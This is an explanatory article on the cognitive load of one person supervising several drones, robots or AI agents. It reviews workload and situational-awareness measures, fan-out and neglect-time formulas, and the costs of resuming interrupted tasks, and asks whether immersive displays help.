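# Cognitive load in supervising many AI systems, and whether immersive displays reduce it

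## The supervisor's job, and how load and awareness are measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and steps in when needed, instead of operating them continuously. Operators of power stations and airliners have worked this way for decades. Drone crews increasingly do so too, as do people who run several AI agents at once. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A practical question is whether an immersive display, which surrounds the viewer or places images in the space around them, lets one person keep track of several systems with less mental strain than ordinary monitors do.

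For example, a fire service supervisor might be watching six drones search a hillside for smoke. Drone 4 has to turn back within about three minutes, because it has 40 per cent of its battery left, is using 3 per cent a minute in a strong wind, and needs ten minutes to get home. Drone 2 has only 25 per cent left, but it is two minutes from base and can keep searching. No alarm has sounded. The screen shows everything the supervisor needs to spot the problem, but the information is spread over several read-outs, among figures for five drones that need no attention.

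Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, expected military operators to end up in this position, handling several supervisory tasks at once. They argued that the automation would have to guarantee a manageable workload as well as a fast response. Cognitive load, which many papers call mental workload, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. In a job like the one on the hillside, much of it comes from reading and sorting. Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, break the operator's work into steps: receive data, extract information, understand the situation, decide, then generate and send commands. Their missions used two drones and one ground robot and produced 60 telemetry variables. Each additional system gives the operator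 more to read even when nothing is wrong with it, which is one reason there is a limit to fan-out, the number of systems one person can keep working at once.

The supervisor who recalls drone 4 in time has what human factors researchers call situational awareness. Mica Endsley, whose definition most of the field uses, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

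| Level | A question about the drones | A question about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What is drone 4's battery level? | Which agent last changed a file? |
| 2. Comprehension | Which drone is using more power than its plan allows? | Is agent 3 making progress or repeating a failed step? |
| 3. Projection | Which drone will have to turn back first? | Which agent will next need a decision from you? |

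A supervisor can answer the level 1 question correctly and still lose the drone, because 40 per cent is alarming only to someone who connects it with the wind and the distance. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 systematic reviews that together cover more than 477 studies, recounts objections that the three levels oversimplify processes that overlap in practice, and that awareness belongs to the whole arrangement of people and tools rather than to one person. The common measures are still based largely on Endsley's scheme.

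### Why the sense and the place of information might matter

Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which he developed from the early 1980s, holds that people have several partly separate attentional resources. Wickens distinguished seeing from hearing, spatial material from verbal material, and perceiving and thinking from responding. He later divided vision into focal vision, used for reading a number, and ambient vision, used for picking up movement and orientation across the whole field of view. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource at the same time, so it matters how a warning reaches the supervisor.

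On the hillside shift, the supervisor can take in a spoken "drone 4, battery" while watching the camera picture from drone 2, but she would have to look away to read the same words in a text box. Likewise, a shrinking ring around drone 4 on the map, showing how far it can still fly, lets her make a spatial judgement instead of a calculation with three numbers.

The theory gives less support to the idea that a headset must reduce load. The supervisor still has to look at and read a text panel that floats to the left of the map, so moving it there uses no new resource unless ambient vision can detect a change in the panel. Changing how a warning arrives also doesn't reduce the thought needed to decide what to do, such as whether to recall drone 4 or let it finish its strip. The earlier experiments that Roldán and colleagues review fit this mixed expectation. Combining sight with spatial sound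 improved awareness, but the effect of sound and touch on how well people operate a remote robot remained unclear.

### Rating the load

Roldán and colleagues describe the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) as the most common way of measuring load. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they performed. In the full version, they also compare these six dimensions in fifteen pairs, picking the one in each pair that mattered more to their load. A dimension's weight is the number of times they picked it, divided by fifteen. Each dimension appears in only five pairs, so no weight can exceed one third, even for a task whose load is almost entirely mental. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the ratings.

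That choice can determine whether a headset appears to reduce load. In this invented example, a supervisor works one shift with monitors and one with a headset, and gives the following ratings from 0 to 100. A high performance rating means she thinks she did badly.

| Dimension | Times picked | Monitors | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 55 |
| Time demand | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 60 |
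| Frustration | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Performance | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| **Plain average** | | **50** | **50** |
| **Weighted score** | | **64** | **54** |

The headset leaves the plain average unchanged but lowers the weighted score by ten points, because the supervisor never picked physical demand and so its rise from 10 to 45 is not counted. Neither total shows that neck strain has replaced some of her mental strain.

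Criticism of the questionnaire has grown along with its use. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that a summed score may obscure the individual factors, and that NASA's researchers did not design the scale for human–computer interaction. Kosch and colleagues still consider its simplicity an advantage. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and reported severe problems in how researchers apply the concept of mental workload. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gives the scale 38 per cent on a checklist for good scale design. The scale passes on defining what it measures but fails on the number of people who tried out the initial items.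 The NASA-TLX is still useful for comparing two displays, but a study that reports only the total leaves out the scores for individual factors, which are more informative.

The Bedford scale is quicker. Alan Roscoe and George Ellis developed it with test pilots at the British aerospace research establishment in Bedford. The operator works down a short decision tree (could you complete the task, was the workload tolerable, was it satisfactory without reduction?) and picks a number from 1 to 10, which mostly reflects how much spare capacity was left for other tasks. Supervisors need that spare capacity when a second drone gets into trouble, so it is sensible to ask them about it. But a single number doesn't show what caused the load, and people are not always good judges of capacity they did not have to use. Ratings given after a shift, on either scale, also hide how the load changed over time.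 An hour of calm and three frantic minutes can produce the same figure as an hour of moderate work.

### Testing awareness

Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to find out what a supervisor knows. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the display and asks factual questions at all three levels of awareness, similar to those in the table of drones and agents. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the mission. An operator who is confident but wrong scores badly on SAGAT but might still score well on a self-rating.

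The evidence for SAGAT is the strongest for any awareness measure, but its independence is limited. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a synthesis of 152 studies in which SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected from theory in 85.5 per cent of cases, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the prescribed procedure. SPAM, a rival technique in which people answer questions while the task continues, did so in 64 per cent. The synthesis is Endsley's own, as is all the other evidence *Measuring Situation Awareness* presents for SAGAT's validity, although her reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers. These percentages also assume that the expected differences were real.

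SAGAT has other weak points. Freezing the task is rarely possible outside a simulator. Experts have to write new questions for each task, and the result depends on the quality of those questions. A question may also alert the operator to something she had ignored, so that she watches drone 4 more closely after the freeze than she otherwise would. The evidence on whether this happens is thin, though none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised load. SAGAT is also hard to use for comparing displays, because a good display can spare people from memorising what they can retrieve at a glance. When that display is blanked, a supervisor who knew exactly where to look may score no better than one who was lost.

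The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, avoids the freeze by having operators rate themselves afterwards. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give its formula. Operators rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on their attention (*D*), four the attention they could supply (*S*), and three their understanding of the situation (*U*). The score is

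*SART = U − (D − S)*

and can run from −14 to 46. Load is thus part of the awareness score by construction. If a headset makes the work feel calmer and each of the three demand items drops by two points, SART rises by six, even if the supervisor knows no more about drone 4 than before. Unsurprisingly, most of the studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* that compared SART with question-based tests found no significant correlation, while SART did correlate with the NASA-TLX. Operators also tend to rate their awareness higher when things turned out well. A gain on SART alone is therefore weak evidence that a display improved awareness.

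How much of this applies to real control rooms is uncertain. Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed the available techniques for military command centres, prompted in part by friendly-fire deaths in Iraq, and concluded that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for that setting. Most validation work since then has been done in simulators.

### Spare capacity and signals from the body

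A secondary task measures load without asking the supervisor to rate it. While watching the drones, she presses a key whenever she hears a tone, and slower or missed responses indicate that the main job leaves her less attention to spare. The secondary task can add to the load it measures, and some people will neglect the drones to keep up with the tones. Wickens's theory suggests another flaw. Because the tones use hearing, a display that overloads her vision may barely affect her responses, and a visual secondary task might lead to the opposite conclusion about the same display.

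Physiological estimates use heart rate, brain activity recorded from the scalp (EEG), eye movements and pupil width. They run continuously, so they could in principle pick out the three frantic minutes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, compared such signals with direct tests of awareness. Of the ten studies they covered that used eye tracking alongside SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation between any eye measure and the test scores. Eye tracking shows where a person looked, which is at best the perception level of awareness, because a supervisor can look at "40 per cent" without drawing any conclusion from it.

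Heart rate is even harder to interpret. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes three studies of display design, and in two of them heart rate was higher with the displays that gave better awareness. Heart rate also rises with workload, so an increase in someone wearing a headset could mean that the operator is engaged or overburdened. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, and a headset and a monitor wall are seldom equally bright.

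### Load, awareness and performance can part ways

Load, awareness and performance need separate measures because none of them can stand in for the others. For example, one supervisor on the hillside might be chatting and not have looked at drone 4 for ten minutes when its software detects a low battery and flies it home. Her load is low and her performance is perfect, but she is unaware of the problem. Another supervisor might notice the low battery early, work out the remaining range and send the recall. Her load is high and her awareness is excellent, but she loses the drone because the radio link fails.

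Experiments also show that awareness and load can vary separately. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles in a space station inspection task. Overall, awareness fell by about 20 per cent as load rose. For 30 per cent of the participants, however, awareness correlated with neither their own load ratings nor their results on a secondary task, and for another 50 per cent it correlated with only one of the two. A group average can therefore hide that the supposed trade-off does not hold for many of the participants.

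Awareness and performance also don't always improve together. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people use a tablet to guide a simulated swarm of 20 robots towards a target and away from hazards. The participants got better at the task over repeated attempts, but their awareness stayed the same. Wattearachchi and colleagues also cite a study of pilots in a new fighter aircraft whose awareness improved without a matching improvement in mission performance, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics to the new information.

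*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues had objected to a synthesis by Endsley that selected results by statistical significance, which makes such associations look stronger than they are. Since awareness only partly predicts performance, a display experiment that measures awareness alone doesn't show whether the supervisor would have saved more drones.

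### Too little to do

Low load can also be a problem. When automation does nearly everything, the supervisor may drift away from the task and be slow to take over when something breaks, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. After the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed up by testing intermediate divisions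 of work between person and computer, which might keep the operator involved.

Boredom also makes supervision harder. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Yet the second-best participant scored only 1 per cent below the best, despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He looked back at the vehicles periodically, just often enough to help the automation when necessary. Well-timed attention seems to have mattered more than constant attention, but only one participant's strategy supports this, and Cummings and colleagues left open how often and for how long a supervisor should look back.

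Researchers disagree about whether a better display could help with boredom. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe two explanations for the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare events as a watch goes on. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and deprive them of a sense of control. Warm and his colleagues answer that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is, which makes the decline more likely. Designers can do much about the problem if Hancock is right. But if Warm is right, a headset may hold a bored supervisor's interest only for a while, and the lasting remedy is to give her a larger part in the work. Under either explanation, a lower NASA-TLX score is an improvement only if she still notices the rare events she is watching for.

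### The displays, and where the viewer stands

The usual baseline is a flat display, which is one or more ordinary monitors showing a map, a table or a drawn 3D scene. A wall of monitors has plenty of room, and several people can look at it together. Virtual reality replaces the view of the room with a computer-generated one, normally through a headset. Mixed reality adds virtual objects to the view of the room, so the supervisor can still see her keyboard and colleagues. Usage of these terms varies. Roldán and colleagues use "augmented reality" only for video from the robots with maps, paths and targets drawn over it, which an ordinary monitor can also show.

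A sandtable is a miniature 3D model of the work area, viewed from outside, that shows each system's position. On the fire service's sandtable, the hillside would be the size of a desk, with six small drones above it at their relative heights. Stacked depth layers place images at different distances from the eye, such as warnings on a transparent pane in front of the map. A headset can simulate these layers, and some desktop screens produce them physically with one panel behind another.

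The supervisor's viewpoint is separate from the equipment, since a headset or a monitor can show the scene from inside or outside. From inside, she sees what she would see from drone 4 or from a spot on the slope. She may see at once that a ridge lies between drone 4 and its base, while the other five drones are behind her or out of sight. From outside, she looks down on the whole area and sees all six drones, but the ridge appears only a few centimetres high. An experiment that compares a headset view from inside with a flat map from above therefore changes both the equipment and the viewpoint. Sometimes other things change too. The virtual reality interfaces of Roldán and colleagues also had robot sounds and vibrating hand controllers.

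## How many systems one person can supervise

Whether the fire service supervisor can handle six drones depends mainly on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a drone keeps working acceptably without her attention, and interaction time is how long she must attend to it before she can leave it alone again. If neglect time is 90 seconds and interaction time is 15 seconds, she can attend to six other drones before the first needs her again, so she can keep seven working.

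Seven is her fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed the measure in 2003. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, it is

*fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7*

Olsen and Goodrich started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, IT / (IT + NT). Fan-out is 1 divided by this share, which here is 15 / 105, or one seventh. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explained the "plus one" as the robot the person has just left, and extended the idea to mixed fleets. In a mixed fleet, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If strong wind cuts drone 4's neglect time to 60 seconds, the supervisor gets back too late, because her five interventions elsewhere take 75 seconds. The average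 neglect time of her six drones is still 85 seconds, which would suggest that she can supervise all of them. She can avoid the delay by returning to drone 4 out of turn, but only if she realises that it needs her sooner.

Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so a fan-out figure means little unless that standard is stated. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while other tasks kept drawing their attention away. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while the performance of a robot that needed an instruction at each junction had dropped to almost nothing. A supervisor who wants more than 40 per cent from the waypoint robot therefore has to return to it in less than 30 seconds.

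### Activity time

Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study of simulated search robots, Olsen and Wood first placed robots at random in a maze and timed them until they got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Video recordings showed that people redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and gave robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

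Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then AT / IT. The two versions differ only in how they count the robot that has the person's attention. If *O* is the proportion of the interaction during which the robot keeps working, then

*AT = O × IT + NT*

A drone that keeps searching while the supervisor instructs it has an *O* of 1, so its activity time is 105 seconds and fan-out is 7. If the drone has to hover until she finishes, *O* is 0, activity time is 90 seconds and fan-out is 6.

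To test the equation, Olsen and Wood gave people 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. The robots had to find ten targets in a maze whose unexplored parts were hidden. Some of the early paid volunteers made little effort, so Olsen and Wood ran the later trials as races with cash prizes for groups of eight people. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

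| Robot's response to an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

If the equation holds, dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same result for every type of robot, because the controls were identical. On the full-size display, the results did not differ by a statistically significant amount between types. This supports the equation only indirectly, because Olsen and Wood calculated the interaction time instead of measuring it, which is why they called it "interaction effort".

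### Waiting for attention

The formula so far assumes that every drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A drone may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one, or it may wait because she has not noticed that anything is wrong. With WT for the total of these waits, the formula becomes

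*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

The drone also waits while the supervisor works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of interaction time. If each intervention on the hillside comes after an average wait of 15 seconds, fan-out drops from seven to 90 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 4, so six drones are now too many for one supervisor.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Unnoticed problems accounted for a mean of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. They made up 63 per cent of all waiting (including the time people spent on decisions) in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Including the waits cut the predicted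 fan-out in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Everyone supervised four aircraft throughout, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could manage seven but not eight. Only three people used each version of the software. Cummings and Mitchell also recorded a problem as unnoticed if an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, even though the operator might have seen the problem and been thinking about it.

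The formula's handling of queues is also questionable. While drone 2 waits, the supervisor is working on drone 5, so the same seconds count once as drone 5's interaction time and again as drone 2's waiting time. Queues also get longer as the fleet grows, so a wait measured with four aircraft can't safely predict the wait with eight. The formula works better as a penalty for leaving vehicles in a poor state than as a count of the vehicles a person can attend to. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. The finding about unnoticed problems matters more here than the exact percentages, because a display might help supervisors notice problems.

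### Where a display can help

The hillside example can show how much difference a display could make. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors, no waiting | 90 s | 15 s | 0 s | 7 |
| Monitors, with waiting | 90 s | 15 s | 15 s | 4 |
| Headset, problems noticed sooner | 90 s | 15 s | 5 s | 5.5 |
| Headset, problems noticed sooner but commands slower | 90 s | 25 s | 5 s | 4 |
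| Monitors, better autopilot | 180 s | 15 s | 15 s | 7 |

A headset that cuts waiting by ten seconds has no net benefit if its hand controllers make each command take ten seconds longer. The better autopilot helps more than either headset because it doubles neglect time, which is how long a drone can safely fly alone. A display can't increase neglect time, but a clear view of what the drone is doing might make a nervous supervisor willing to leave it alone for that long. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner, and thought the effect needed further study.

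Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. A good overview could speed up the first two. In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving commands takes little of the time when someone runs several robots, so slightly clumsy hand controllers might not matter much. But with the robots that stopped at every obstacle, people spent most of their effort on commands. An immersive display with slow controls is therefore less likely to help with simple systems than with capable ones.

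Work with ordinary screens provides some evidence that the display affects fan-out. When Olsen and Wood reduced the display from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600 pixels, the maze no longer fitted and people had to scroll. Interaction effort rose by 46 per cent with the simplest robots and by about 25 per cent with the other two types. The robots and mazes were of the same kinds as before, so the extra effort came from the display. This is good evidence that a display too small for the task lowers fan-out, but it doesn't show that one larger than the task requires would raise it.

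Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was less encouraging. One version of their software showed the mission schedule as a table of text, and another showed it as a coloured timeline, so that people could see clashes between aircraft instead of cross-checking times. The timeline did not significantly shorten the time people took to deal with an aircraft once they had selected it. With three people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

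A third version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggested changes to avoid them. People using it fixated on perfecting the schedule. In the busier session, they took longer to notice problems than people using the most automated version, and longer queues built up late in the mission. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had. A prominent warning about the state of drone 4's battery in half an hour could similarly distract the hillside supervisor from drone 2, which has just stopped moving.

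### Trials with four, eight and twelve robots

A more direct way to find the limit is to add robots until performance falls. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 and 12 robots. Performance improved from four robots to eight, then worsened from eight to twelve. With each increase, workload rose and the average robot achieved less.

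*Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* (Lewis and Sycara, 2011) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Forty-five people took part, 15 in each of three groups, and everyone worked with all three fleet sizes. The site was a maze-like hall full of desks, cabinets and bricks. The screen showed small pictures from all the robots' cameras, a large picture from the selected robot's camera, and a map that the robots' laser scanners gradually filled in. One group did the whole job, sending robots to waypoints, looking for victims and marking them on the map. Another group only explored. The third only watched and aimed the cameras, while the robots followed routes recorded from the exploring group.

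This division showed which part of the job caused the overload. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) report that, with 12 robots, people doing the whole job found half as many victims as people who only handled the cameras, but explored about as much ground as people who only explored. Wang and colleagues concluded that steering the robots limited the size of the fleet, and that designers should automate it first. *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2009) also reports that larger fleets strained navigation more than visual search. Surrounding the supervisor with camera pictures would mostly help with visual search, which people were already handling better.

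The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so the best number of robots could be anywhere between four and twelve. The usual summary of these results, a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control, is more precise than the experiment supports. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had reported the same rise and fall a year earlier, but the set-ups are so similar that the papers probably share at least some participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

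Lewis and Sycara describe another experiment, in which each of 60 pairs of people controlled 24 robots, either by setting waypoints or with an automatic route planner. The pairs with the planner found more victims and marked them more accurately, although their robots covered about the same area. However, the timings suggested that people using the planner were slightly less aware of where a robot was and which way it faced when they turned to it. A map or sandtable that makes position and direction obvious might restore that awareness.

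Adding a second supervisor did not by itself remove the limit. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs who split 24 robots into two sets of 12 with pairs who shared all 24. The pairs who split the robots searched slightly larger areas but found no more victims. Sharing should in principle shorten queues, since whoever is free can respond, but both people then have to keep track of 24 robots instead of 12.

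Another approach replaces live video with stored panoramas that people can look at later, so they don't have to spot a victim while a robot is passing. In an initial test with four robots, the panoramas seemed to ease the time pressure of switching between robots, although people searched somewhat better with live video. The researchers hoped the benefit would show up in larger fleets. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) tested this with 4, 8 and 12 robots in *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*. Overall performance was very similar, with live video still slightly more accurate, so easing the time pressure did not raise the number of robots people could use well.

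*A Novel User-Guided Interface for Robot Search* describes an earlier study in which larger numbers of robots increased both the operator's situational awareness and workload. Extra cameras can show the supervisor more of the site, even as the fleet becomes harder to manage.

### How busy is too busy

Operator utilisation is the share of a mission that the supervisor spends actively working, including perceiving and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including earlier work by Cummings and Guerlain, in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

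This threshold makes the simple fan-out formula look optimistic. On the hillside, each drone takes 15 seconds out of every 105, so four drones keep the supervisor busy for 57 per cent of the time, five for 71 per cent and seven for 100 per cent. At full fan-out she never has a spare moment to look over the fleet, let alone to answer the radio. A 70 per cent ceiling would limit her to four drones even if none of them ever had to wait. (The waiting example also came to four, but only because of the numbers chosen.)

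However, utilisation doesn't measure whether people are busy with the right thing. The operators who kept perfecting their schedule were working hard while aircraft that needed them waited. The 70 per cent figure is a reasonable warning sign when planning control room staffing, but staying below it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice drone 4.

### Why no single number holds

Cummings and Mitchell mention simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Much of that range comes from differences in autonomy. In Olsen and Wood's trials, making the robots smarter and the maze less cluttered raised fan-out from 1.5 to 9.1 with the same controls and screen size. Speed also affects fan-out, which fell from 4.4 to 1.6 when they ran the bouncing robots at five times their slowest speed, because the faster robots reached the next obstacle sooner.

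A person can sometimes keep more systems active than are useful. Slowing robots down to raise fan-out would usually make a search worse. Olsen and Goodrich point out that it increases neglect time but also makes the robots take longer to reach their targets. They also warn that a task can be too small for the fleet. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, even if the supervisor could easily run it.

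A supervisor can fall behind when several robots need help at once, even if the average workload is manageable. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes these bottlenecks from the average demand on an operator's attention. If a gust pushes three drones off course and each takes 15 seconds to correct, the second waits 15 seconds for help and the third waits 30. Drones on the same hillside share weather and often software, so they need help at the same time more often than they would if their problems were independent.

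One person can supervise many more systems by commanding them in groups. If the supervisor directs drones in groups of three, and each group needs her no more often than a single drone did, a fan-out of four covers twelve drones. Group commands also let one person direct a swarm of a hundred robots. The advantage lasts only while the members of a group can share an instruction. When one drone's camera fails, she has to deal with that drone separately, and a group of three has three cameras that can fail.

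The limit also depends on the operator. Crandall and colleagues caution that their neglect and interaction times apply only to operators with the same skills as those they tested, who had never driven the robots before. Motivation can matter as much as skill. When Olsen and Wood introduced prizes, fan-out was much higher and more uniform than with volunteers paid only to turn up. A fire crew in an emergency may therefore be able to supervise more systems than bored students do in an experiment, but over a whole shift it may manage fewer than a short race would suggest.

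### When systems and times are not independent

Fan-out assumes that each system does its own job, unaffected by the others. Crandall and colleagues tested a case where that is not quite true, because any robot in a team could collect any goal. They measured neglect and interaction times with one group of 13 people, used those times to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals, and then had another 24 people do the task with the robots.

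The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, with mostly simple robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They had spread the robots out and waited for goals to appear nearby, ignoring any robot whose area stayed empty. The model still ranked the teams in almost the right order, which is often all a designer needs. The robots' interdependence helped here, but it can also do harm. If drone 4 relays the radio signal for drones 5 and 6, neglecting it for too long puts all three out of contact.

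The formula also treats neglect time and interaction time as fixed, though each can affect the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It could work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so much effort that the supervisor has less free time. Similarly, an AI agent left alone for longer may produce more work to check.

Interaction time probably also grows with the size of the fleet. In Olsen and Wood's speed trials, interaction effort with the bouncing robots fell from 3.5 to 2.5 as fan-out dropped, which they attributed to having fewer robots to monitor and switch between. Suppose the hillside supervisor needs 15 seconds per intervention with one drone, and each additional drone adds one second of looking around. With seven drones, an intervention takes 21 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of only 5.3. With six, it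 takes 20 seconds and fan-out is 5.5, which is still too low, so she can supervise at most five. A display that showed her at a glance which drone needed intervention could save some of those extra seconds, provided that moving her attention to that drone took less time than the display saved.

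## What switching between screens and systems costs

The fire service supervisor is studying drone 2's camera picture, trying to decide whether a grey patch is smoke or mist, when a tone warns her about drone 4's battery. She finds drone 4's panel among six similar ones and works out from the drone's battery level, its distance from base and the wind speed that it has to come home. She clicks to recall it, then reopens drone 2's panel and has to remember why she was looking at it. Drone 2 has flown on, so the patch is no longer in the picture. Meanwhile, drone 6 has stopped moving, and nothing on the screen alerts her.

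Clicking to switch takes a second, but finding the panels, working out what each drone is doing and checking for changes take much longer. In fan-out terms, these steps lengthen both the interaction time and the time other drones spend waiting. A new display might speed up some of these steps but not others.

### Picking up an interrupted task

Resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) measured it in 96 students who planned missions for simulated tanks. About every two minutes, a radar task took over the screen for 30 to 45 seconds. After each interruption, students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first move, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves at other times.

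An interruption slows more than the first move after it. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, recorded 13,377 interruptions of the same game among 375 students. Moves kept getting faster for about 15 seconds after each interruption, and the total delay came to four or five seconds. The hillside supervisor spends only 15 seconds on each drone, so if she recovered at the same rate, she would leave each one just as she got back up to speed. The comparison is rough. Recalling a drone takes less planning than a tank mission, but the students' game paused during each interruption, while drones keep moving when the supervisor turns to another one.

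The best-known explanation for the lag is the memory-for-goals model, which Altmann and Trafton (2002) tested by simulating how people solve a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. In this model, each goal in memory has a level of activation, and a person acts on whichever goal is most active. Thinking about a goal raises its activation, which then decays over time. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simplified equation that works for periods of up to a few tens of seconds:

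*activation = ln(n / √T)*

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the number of seconds since the goal first formed. If the supervisor thinks "check the grey patch" four times in four seconds, the goal's activation is ln(4 / 2) = 0.69. After 30 seconds on drone 4, it has dropped to ln(4 / √34) = −0.38. If she has just thought about recalling drone 4 four times in four seconds, that newer goal has an activation of 0.69 and continues to direct her attention. To return to the patch, she needs a cue that raises the old goal's activation by more than 1.07. In the model, a cue is anything she sees or thinks of that she associates with the goal. The patch itself would be a good cue if it were still visible.

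A supervisor could therefore prepare by rehearsing her goal before she leaves drone 2. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, eight of whom got an eight-second warning before each interruption. During the warning they could look at the task but not act on it. Judging by what participants said aloud, those with the warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those without it. They noted what to do next more often than what they had just done. The warning helped people resume faster in the first 20-minute session, but by the third session the other group had caught up.

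The eight-second warning saved about four seconds at most. In the larger 2007 experiment, four extra seconds of warning saved about one second. A warning that freezes the supervisor's controls would therefore take more time than it saved. Trafton and colleagues thought a second or two might be enough for a practised operator, which would reduce the time lost, but they didn't test so short a warning.

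Evidence about cues is also mixed. In the 2004 experiments, students who could see the task during the warning resumed it sooner than students who faced a blank screen, but the difference was statistically significant only when the warning lasted eight seconds. The difference arose mainly because longer warnings slowed the blank-screen group. The 2007 experiment found no benefit from keeping the task visible, but its longest warning was 4.3 seconds, so the two results don't contradict each other.

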